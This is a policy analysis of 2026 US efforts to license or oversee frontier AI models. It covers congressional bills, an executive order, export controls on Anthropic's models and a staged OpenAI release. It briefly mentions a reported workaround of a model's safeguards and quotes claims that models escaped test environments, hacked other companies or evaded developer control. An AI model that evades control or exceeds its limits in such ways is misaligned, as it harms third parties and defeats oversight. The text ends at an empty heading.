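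Companies would also have to enter each frontier model in a public registry at NIST before release. They could contest the need to register, and the bill sets no specific fine for not registering.

### The AI Safety Board bill

By late September, Warner was pushing a stronger bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, with Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Andy Kim of New Jersey. The bill centers on an AI Safety Board. It would extend the period of access before release from 21 days to 45 and add enforceable safety standards and deadlines for reporting incidents.

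The standards are the most important change. Under S. 5061, a company could ignore a serious danger that the NSA found. An enforceable standard makes some findings binding, but it is weaker than a license if the company may judge its own compliance and release the model at its own risk. A factory is in the same position when a law limits pollution but requires no permit. The 45 days partly make up for this weakness, because officials could spot a likely violation in time to warn the company or take it to court. Incident deadlines help with dangers that the tests miss, although by then people are already using the model.

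On September 29, 2026, the same day as a White House accord on AI, Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips a recorded vote and fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Cruz was negotiating a different AI safety bill, and passing Warner's would have preempted those talks. The objection ended the bill's chances before the election, since Warner expected Congress to be away until after November 3, but it shows very little about how many senators would support the bill in an ordinary vote. Warner promised to keep pushing it.

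### The Commerce Committee's rival plans

Cruz's partners in the other negotiation were John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. The three senators had published no text by mid-September, so accounts of the bill's terms come from aides and lobbyists. Stan reports that the bill would impose a duty of care, requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain unsafe releases, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the senators were debating whether the Commerce Secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions.

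Letting the secretary demand evidence before a launch would shift some of the work of finding dangers from officials to the company. If the secretary could also block the launch when the evidence was poor, a careful company would seek informal approval first. The result might closely resemble licensing, but without the published criteria and deadlines of a good licensing law.

The effect of a blocking order also depends on whether the company may release the model while a court reviews the order. If it may, the order is nearly useless against open weights, because people will have copied them before the judge rules. If it must wait, even a mistaken order could delay the release by months while competitors sell newer models. Congress could reduce both problems by requiring courts to rule within a few weeks, though judges would then have little time to learn what makes a model dangerous.

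The senators had not agreed on who should run the tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test and verify their models. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a wider dispute over how far the bill should go, in which Maria Cantwell of Washington, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, aired her concerns publicly. Cruz had canceled a committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

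Semafor quoted OpenAI's Chris Lehane urging Congress to show "a bias toward meaningful action over policy perfection". But by September 29, Cruz and Klobuchar were telling Everett and Gold that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz said any committee vote would have to come in the "lame duck" session, between the election and the end of the Congress.

Cantwell published a separate plan on October 7. The plan, described in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), consists of six principles and is not drafted as a bill. NIST would write enforceable standards covering cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, and AI agents that escape from secure testing environments. Open-source models would get specialized standards. Cantwell proposed that companies should not release a covered model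 until an independent audit confirms that it meets the standards.

Cantwell did not call that last condition a license, but it comes closer to one than anything in S. 2938 or S. 5061, because the company has to wait for approval that an auditor can refuse. The government would write the standard, and an outside auditor would apply it to each model. If developers choose and pay their own auditors, they may look for lenient ones, so the government would need some control over who can audit. The MONITOR Act later addressed this by licensing auditors. Cantwell's outline also leaves open which models it covers, as the 2023 framework largely did.

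By early December 2026, Congress had enacted none of these proposals, and the pending bills had about a month left before they would lapse.

### One model under three bills

Tarn, the imaginary company from the first section, has a model that finds flaws in hospital software and plans to start selling access to it on March 1. Suppose Tarn used 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train the model, and that each bill is already law and covers it.

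| | S. 2938 | S. 5061 | AI Safety Board bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the model before release | The Energy Department | The NSA, plus infrastructure operators and their software suppliers in its testing environment | The government |
| When | Whenever the department asks | By February 8 | From January 15 |
| Who can stop the release because of the hospital flaws | Nobody | Nobody | Officials enforcing the safety standards, if the release would break one |

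Under S. 2938, the department could have asked for Tarn's plans before training began. In January its testers find the hospital flaws and report them. Tarn reads the report and still launches on March 1, which the bill allows. If Tarn had refused to hand over the weights, it could not have launched legally, and the fines would have started. If it had trained an equally capable model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, the department would have had no right to see it.

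Under S. 5061, the amount of computing makes no difference. Tarn has to give the NSA the weights by February 8 and register the model before launch. A company that makes hospital software tries the model in the NSA's testing environment and fixes two flaws before March 1 but needs until April to fix a third. The NSA advises Tarn to wait. Tarn can decline, and if the NSA is still testing on March 1, Tarn can launch without hearing from the agency.

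The Safety Board bill would move the start of access to January 15, giving the hospital software company 24 more days. If the standards require safeguards against cyberattacks and Tarn has none, launching on March 1 would break the law, and officials would have had more than six weeks to warn Tarn. If no standard covers the problem, Tarn can launch.

Selling access at least lets Tarn add safeguards after release. Suppose instead that it publishes the weights on March 1, after giving the NSA access on time, and the NSA finds a much worse flaw on March 10. Under S. 5061, the agency can still send Tarn its guidance, but Tarn can no longer add safeguards to the copies that other people have downloaded.

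## The 2026 export licenses and White House approvals of AI models

While senators debated their bills, the Trump administration began deciding case by case who could use the newest models. In June 2026 it used export law against two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic took them off the market. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released a new model only to customers that officials had cleared. Critics call this de facto licensing, meaning that companies must in practice get government approval that no statute requires.

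### Mythos and Executive Order 14409

Trump rescinded Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, calling its testing requirements too burdensome. The administration changed course after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company withheld it from the public. By May 5, the White House was "preparing to become a gatekeeper" for the most powerful models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that officials argued for weeks over how restrictive and how mandatory a testing program should be. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2.

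Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the NSA decides which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers may ask whether the order covers a model, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help officials choose "trusted partners" who get it early. The government's 30 days come before the partners get the model, so the public may wait more than 30 days. Because the tests measure only cyber abilities, the order would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking.

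Under one clause of the order, nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The administration has since cited the order as proof that its program is voluntary, but the clause only avoids giving agencies new power to require licenses. It doesn't forbid them to use powers they already have, and a later section preserves those powers. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a company could not use the clause to fight a license requirement based on another law.

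The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the order did not define "covered frontier model" and provided no new money. It also warned that a voluntary program could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part. Ten days after the order was signed, the administration turned to a mandatory power.

### The license requirement for Mythos and Fable

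Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in the second week of June. AP's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) describes it as a limited version of Mythos 5, a model that very few customers could use. Researchers at Amazon then reported a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters, this workaround let the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produce demonstration code. Anthropic considered the weaknesses minor and common to other companies' models. The administration thought Anthropic had not taken the warning seriously, and on Friday, June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter.

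Export licensing usually works from public lists. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control technology with both civilian and military uses, and the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorts controlled items into categories. But BIS can also privately inform a single company by letter that a particular kind of transaction now needs a license. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that BIS has sent these "is informed" letters fairly regularly to companies exporting chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually about specific buyers.

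Lutnick's letter was much broader. According to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026), Anthropic had to apply for "an individually-validated license" before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, including the United States, or face criminal and civil penalties. Export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". Anthropic's own foreign employees therefore needed a license to use the company's models.

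The letter's export restrictions did not forbid Anthropic to serve Americans. But Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it had no technical way to block only foreigners on short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone that night, including American customers.

Lutnick cited two legal powers. One lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown, a law firm, thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for concern about that risk, but it found no precedent for a license requirement on these grounds that covered every foreigner in every country.

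Lawyers also doubted that using a model counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a deemed export requires the "release" of technology, and a Fable user receives only answers, not the model's weights or source code. BIS had said in three advisory opinions, the latest in 2014, that remote use of software is not an export. A bill pending in Congress would give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that authority.

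The government could reply that a foreign laboratory can train its own model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions, a technique called distillation. Anthropic had itself accused Chinese companies of doing this. But according to the same essay, programmers can, with effort, reconstruct source code from a compiled program, and the export rules still do not treat giving a foreigner the compiled program as a deemed export. These arguments make Lutnick's theory look weak.

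In a June 18 letter, House members of both parties questioned what seemed to them a significant new use of export powers (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, leaving little for a court to stop.

### How the restriction ended

The department lifted the controls in two steps. On June 26, Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of organizations from the license requirement for Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Fable stayed under the original restriction and that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On June 30, he withdrew the controls on both models.

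According to DW's summary of the letter, Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks and address them, to report malicious activity, and to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick could reimpose the requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. The commitments resemble the conditions of a license, and one covered models that did not yet exist. None required Fable to pass a test. When Mythos returned, Axios could not establish how Anthropic had dealt with the bypass that set off the dispute, so another developer whose model had a similar flaw would not have known what to fix.

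According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the controls had not gone through an interagency review and that the law did not require one. The lack of review helps explain how the department moved so quickly, but it also meant that no other agency had to agree that the danger justified the order.

### OpenAI's limited release

When OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked it to start with a small group of government-approved partners. Axios called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Lutnick spoke with Sam Altman on June 24 and, according to a person familiar with the talks, wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

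OpenAI opened the preview on June 26 to about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026) reports that OpenAI sent officials the names of proposed customers and the officials gave feedback. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it did not want this process to become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer systems.

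The model was safe enough to release under the "Cyber Critical" threshold in OpenAI's internal rules. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete attack by itself. OpenAI acknowledged that such thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model. The government may have had good reason to want more evidence, but it had not published a threshold of its own.

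CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, then ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported on July 8 that the administration had given a "green light", and OpenAI released the model to the public the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Altman said the company had made many changes during its talks with officials, including Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

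A White House official disputed the phrase "green light", though OpenAI said it had received one. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies."

| | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the government acted | Open to very few customers | On public release for less than a week | Unreleased |
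| What the government did | Required an export license on June 12 | Required an export license on June 12 | Asked OpenAI to limit the launch |
| Customers allowed from June 26 | Organizations on Lutnick's list | None | About 20 companies |
| End of the restriction | June 30 | June 30 | July 9 |

### The unpublished framework

By the August 1 deadline, officials finished the voluntary framework that the June order called for, but they declined to publish it. The order had classified the cyber tests and the threshold for coverage, but not the framework. An official told Axios that just because things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

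*Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), an Axios report, describes the framework based on accounts from people briefed on White House meetings about it. The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either phrase. During the 30-day review, the government keeps the model in a high-security environment and logs who uses it. Officials from several agencies take part. They encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, so testers see nearly what the public will get but have little time to ask for changes, and the company may already have used the model internally for months.

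The framework excludes open-weight models and specifies that nothing in it restricts them after release. A developer could therefore avoid the review by publishing a model's weights, even though nobody can reverse such a release.

Companies outside the briefings knew less about the framework. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller laboratories were unhappy because they could not tell which models it covered, what the thresholds were, or who the trusted partners were. Semafor pointed out that they might have to decide whether to join without reading the terms. Tarn, the imaginary developer, could have asked officials whether the framework covered its model, but it would have had no published rule to check their answer against.

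### The September accord and the SI Force

On September 29, the day Ted Cruz blocked Warner's bill, Trump signed a voluntary accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord committed the companies to internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

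The following week, Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence (SI) Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The task force adopted a charter on October 15 (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*) and told the laboratories to report incidents in which their models went rogue. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but the accord gives it no penalty to impose.

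The accord originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists those that the task force and the companies agreed to on December 3. By December 31, each company is to hire an outside auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim for an independent board committee to have met to review compliance.

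The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company that signs a contract on December 31 will have met its commitment even if the auditor has examined nothing, and the published commitments do not let an auditor delay a release. In this respect, the companies committed to less under the accord than the government asked of OpenAI in June. Some of the late-2026 bills would write approval into law and give outside examiners a role in it.

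### Whether this amounts to licensing

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published in August by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, made the fullest case that the administration's actions amount to licensing. Adam Conner, who wrote it, argues that the steps created a licensing system in combination, because the administration was deciding what standards models had to meet, who could use them early, and when the public could have them. Conner regards the export controls as an implicit threat to every other developer. A company that has just seen the government force a competitor's models off the market is less likely to treat a government request as optional.

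People with quite different politics agree that the United States already has a form of AI licensing. Roytburg and Nolan report that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, has argued that the country has had an "informal" licensing regime, without consistent rules, since Mythos. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton business school told Fortune that the arrangement was effectively a "backdoor licensing regime".

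"De facto" is too weak a label for Mythos and Fable, because Commerce imposed a formal license requirement backed by criminal penalties, even if it may have exceeded its authority. The label fits GPT-5.6 better. No order stopped OpenAI from launching on June 26, so the White House official was right about the law, but OpenAI also had no order to appeal. OpenAI said it agreed to the preview because that was "the strongest path to broader availability", which implies that it expected more trouble if it refused.

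The administration's other defense is that the danger left no time for a slower process. This argument is strong in Fable's case, because the model was already on sale and at least one team knew how to get around its safeguards. Even a three-week procedure would have left it available throughout. A person familiar with the GPT-5.6 talks told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities and they wanted to be sure of its safeguards.

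Urgency justifies acting before there is a published rule, but it does not explain why no rule followed. Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could publish a control in a holding category of its export list, so that every developer would know which abilities concern the government. Officials would first have had to identify those abilities, and in mid-June they may not have known what they were. By August they had spent two months writing a framework, which they also kept private.

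In 2023, Senator Durbin doubted that Congress could respond to AI quickly or with enough expertise. In 2026, the executive branch imposed a license requirement in a day, made exceptions after two weeks, and lifted it after 18 days. CAISI tested GPT-5.6 in time for a public launch 13 days after the preview began. At least for a handful of models, speed was less of a problem than the companies not knowing what they had to show. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the extra testing made any of these models safer.

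### The fear of political retaliation

Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the government when the June letter arrived. In February, the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) traces the dispute to Anthropic's request for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions.

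Two courts reached different conclusions about the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August, a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Most developers can influence their models, so the same reasoning could apply to Anthropic's competitors. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

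These cases concern military purchasing, and neither resolved why Commerce acted in June. Just Security found it unclear why Commerce had singled out Anthropic, and reported speculation that the company was a target. Fable was already public and GPT-5.6 was not, and OpenAI had been discussing its release with officials since before the June 12 letter. These differences may explain why Anthropic got a threat of prosecution while OpenAI got a request over a model with similar abilities, a contrast that otherwise looks suspicious. The warning about Fable came from Amazon, and Commerce lifted the controls within three weeks. Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

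Conner worries more about what a president could do with this power in secret. Officials might name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. They might hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's in which the president's family had invested, or demand changes to what a model says about politics as a condition of release. Conner offers no evidence that any of this has happened, but the public might not find out if it did, because the list of partners and the terms of approval are private.

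A published standard would let a judge compare how officials had treated two companies with similar models, though it would not prevent retaliation. Without a standard, neither Anthropic nor Commerce could easily prove whether Commerce had singled out the company. Conner would let the president restrict a model temporarily if Congress required disclosure and court review. Anthropic took a similar position the day it shut down its models. In the statement quoted in *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026), it said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a process set out in statute.

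## The bills of late 2026: licensing models or licensing their auditors

Three proposals from the second half of 2026 would write into law the kind of power Anthropic said the government should have. Each would put a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government stop a dangerous model, but they differ on what needs permission beforehand. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would instead license the private auditors who examine the largest developers. A draft called the SAFE AI Act, by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside the companies and hold models to federal safety standards.

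### A license for each model

Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. A news release carried by Targeted News Service described it as part of a "major AI safety package". In a September essay, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff had argued that Congress should require independent monitors inside AI companies.

The comparison of the three bills by Hashim and colleagues leaves most of MONITOR's design unsettled. It gives no test for which models count as advanced, and it omits the steps of an application, the standard for approval, the deadline for a decision, the grounds for refusal, the route of appeal and the penalties. General administrative law would fill some of these gaps if the statute did not. The Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to decide license applications within a reasonable time and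 lets applicants challenge a refusal in court. But a reasonable time might be a month or a year, and a judge can do little with an appeal unless the law sets a standard against which to judge the refusal.

The bill's effect also depends on how much weight officials would have to give the findings of its independent verification organizations. If officials nearly always followed the findings, a private firm would in practice decide which models Americans can use. If they repeated the tests, the government would need the staff that the verifiers were supposed to make unnecessary. Suppose a verifier concludes that Tarn's safeguards will stop customers from attacking hospitals, and CAISI's own testers disagree. A statute could let officials refuse approval anyway, or make them accept the finding unless they can show an error. Tarn's chance of launching on March 1 may depend on which rule the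 statute sets.

### Whom the FRONTIER Act would cover

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, had three Republican and two Democratic sponsors when Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. It grew out of a June draft called the Great American AI Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says the bill keeps the core of that draft but drops the sections on the workforce, cybersecurity and research. The post calls it "a visibility bill at heart" because most of its rules require developers to disclose information.

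The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. It sorts these developers into tiers by money, and those in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model by the day of release; report critical safety incidents, usually within 72 hours |
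| Large | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | File a disclosure statement; publish a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year to check compliance with it |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Retain a licensed auditor to judge whether the company's safety measures are adequate |

A developer has to meet both the revenue and the spending thresholds to move up a tier. This protects startups that have raised a lot of money but earned little. It also means a laboratory could spend $20 billion on a model, sell nothing, use the model only for its own research, and stay in the lowest tier. It would not need a framework or an auditor, even though the bill requires higher-tier companies to report on the risks of internal use every three months. The regulator could not close this gap, because the bill lets it raise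 the thresholds but not lower them.

A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, which makes the statement look a little like a license. But the company only has to supply names, addresses, owners and contacts and pay a fee, and the bill gives officials no grounds to reject the filing. The fine for not filing is $10,000 a day, which a company in this tier would hardly notice. The maximum fine for breaching the transparency and incident-reporting rules is $1 million per violation per day.

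All the safety duties concern "catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving someone help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

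For Tarn, whether an attack meets the definition depends on how widely hospitals use the flawed software. An attack that shuts down one small clinic probably falls below the threshold, while an attack on a program that runs in 500 hospitals could easily injure more than 50 people. A thousand separate attacks that each injured three people would not count, although together they would do far more harm.

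### What the auditors would check

The bill creates two kinds of audit. The first is a yearly compliance audit, which checks whether a company did what its own framework promised, and the auditor needs no license. If Tarn promised to test for dangerous hacking abilities once a year, and did so, it passes. The second is done by an independent verification organization, which would judge whether once a year is often enough. Only very large developers would need the second kind, and they would have to give the organization unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The organization would report at least every six months to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften the findings first.

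The verifier has to judge whether the company achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a verifier estimates a 1 percent chance that a model will help someone kill 20,000 people, and expects it to save 500 lives through faster drug research. The expected loss is 200 lives, so on a simple count the model passes. Many people would want a regulator to refuse it anyway. The verifier would also have to forecast the benefits, which experts in hacking or biological weapons are not trained to do. The developer will probably have the most optimistic figures.

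To get a license, a verifier would submit a plan describing its tests and methods, how it will keep them up to date with the technology, its procedure for correcting problems, and its staff's qualifications. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate to ensure acceptable levels of mitigation. The government would therefore still have to decide what counts as good testing, but once for each verifier rather than for every model.

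A verifier could lose its license if its plan proved misleading, if it failed to follow the plan, if it lost its independence, or if new technology made its methods obsolete. It could also lose it if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. This last rule gives verifiers a good reason not to flatter their clients. It also encourages them to list every weakness they can think of to protect their licenses, which might make it hard for officials to tell serious warnings from defensive ones.

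### How a FRONTIER emergency order would work

This bill does not require a verifier to approve a model before release. A verifier that decides a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use.

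A provisional order would require only a preliminary determination and expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. In each order, the Secretary would have to state the basis for it and what the developer must do to have it lifted. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court in Washington. Penalties for violations would run up to $10 million a day, and willful violations would be crimes.

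In the dispute over Fable, these rules would have let Lutnick act just as fast, but he would have had to argue that a workaround for finding software flaws created a material risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. He would also have had to publish, or at least give Anthropic, the conditions for ending the restriction. The bill makes emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But officials could still use export law if they gave a different reason, and in June Lutnick cited the danger of foreign military intelligence services getting the models.

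The word "imminent" may also restrain officials less than it appears to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. Read literally, the definition requires only the risk to be near, even if the disaster is years away. The model in the drug-research example would then meet the verifiers' standard and qualify for an emergency order on the same day. A court might read the definition more narrowly, but the drafters could fix the problem by requiring that the harm itself be likely within a stated time.

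### Trahan's November revision

In November, Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a revised FRONTIER Act. It would let the government issue corrective orders, have the government assign evaluators to developers, and set up an Office of AI Security. Each change responds to a weakness in the July version.

Trahan's office describes no step in the July bill between a verifier's recommendation and an emergency order. A company with sloppy security but no imminent catastrophe might therefore ignore the recommendation and pay, at most, a fine for some related violation. A corrective order would let officials require the company to fix its security without first claiming that a catastrophe is imminent.

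Government assignment addresses a problem in the July bill, under which developers would have chosen their own verifiers. Few companies have revenue above $5 billion and spend $10 billion on AI in three years, so a verifier that lost one client might lose a quarter of its income. The July bill bars compliance auditors from having a financial interest in the developer or accepting payment that depends on the result, and it requires the Under Secretary to write conflict-of-interest rules for verifiers. Those rules would stop crude bribery, but a developer could still drop a strict verifier when the contract ended. If officials make the assignments, a verifier can be strict without the client dropping it, though it has a reason to please the officials.

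The new office would replace one that the July bill creates in only a single line of its definitions, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong post. That regulator would have had 180 days to write rules for safety frameworks, licensing verifiers and deciding when a modified model needs a new assessment, while also setting up the system for incident reports. *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, also from Trahan's office, shows that the June draft had given the job to CAISI, with $100 million a year for 2027 through 2029.

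According to Hashim and colleagues, the revised bill still has no binding federal safety standards. It no longer displaces stronger state laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) had judged the June draft harmful on balance because it overrode state law, even though Bullock thought it the best federal framework proposed up to then. The revision has also lost Trahan a partner, at least for now. Obernolte, who led the July bill, has not formally joined the revised one, although Trahan has said they are still talking.

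### Government evaluators inside the company

Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and a discussion draft on December 2, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. It was the only one of the three bills with sponsors from both parties in early December, since Maloy is a Utah Republican. In her office's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs said that "no industry gets to police itself" and complained that companies were writing their own rules while their models broke out of test environments and hacked other companies.

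The draft would set binding federal safety standards and let the Commerce Secretary block dangerous models. Evaluators inside the company would make that power more useful, because they are much more likely than outside officials to notice a danger in time. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, such as an AI agent breaking into a stranger's server.

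SAFE goes further than the other two bills in regulating development itself. It would let CAISI require companies to specify and follow "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, and to keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems build their successors without people.

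A limit on inputs would be fairly easy to check, because an evaluator can count units of computing power. Capability has no agreed unit, and a model can improve a great deal at hacking while barely improving at chemistry. Under the quoted wording, the companies would also specify the bounds, so the rule would be weak unless CAISI could reject a bound that is too loose.

Most of the draft would take effect 18 months after enactment, although the Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues call the delay the draft's biggest problem. The July FRONTIER Act is not clearly faster. Its rules for verifiers are due after 180 days, and very large developers would have to retain a verifier within a year of the government licensing the first one with room for a client. That also comes to about 18 months if the government licenses such a verifier on the day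 the rules come out. If no applicant ever qualifies, the duty to retain a verifier never begins.

### The case for licensing auditors

The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, praises FRONTIER for leaving detailed technical standards out of the statute. The foundation argues that industry specialists have more expertise and capacity than the government, and that competition gives them a reason to improve. The Commerce Department would set the licensing criteria and step in only when a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

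*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner about the June draft, explains why Congress should not simply pay CAISI to run the tests: "the tests don't exist yet." Researchers can attack a model and learn a lot, but they cannot tell when they have tested it enough to call it safe. If so, it helps to have several organizations try different methods, because a single agency that chose the wrong method might require it for years.

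The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same fact. It warned that the third-party audits in a framework proposed by OpenAI relied on methods nobody had developed, and that the framework's duties, though presented as a list, had to be carried out in sequence and had unstated prerequisites. FRONTIER has the same difficulty at the licensing stage. The Under Secretary must find a verifier's plan adequate to ensure acceptable safety, and an honest official who believes the Examiner piece could not make that finding. The official would have to either refuse every applicant, leaving the largest developers without a verifier, or accept plans that are merely the best available. The second option seems better, but the statute would have to permit it explicitly, and the public should not then treat a verifier's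 approval as proof of safety.

Licensing auditors also keeps officials further from individual releases. That is a serious advantage after the summer of 2026, with an administration running what the Center for American Progress calls a de facto licensing system. A president could not punish a company by refusing its application, because AI companies would not apply for licenses. But the president's appointees would license the verifiers and, under the November revision, assign them. A verifier's license can be revoked if technology has made its methods obsolete, and officials could say that about almost any method in this field. A verifier might therefore hesitate to clear a company that the White House disliked, and such pressure would be harder to see than a refused application.

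### The case against

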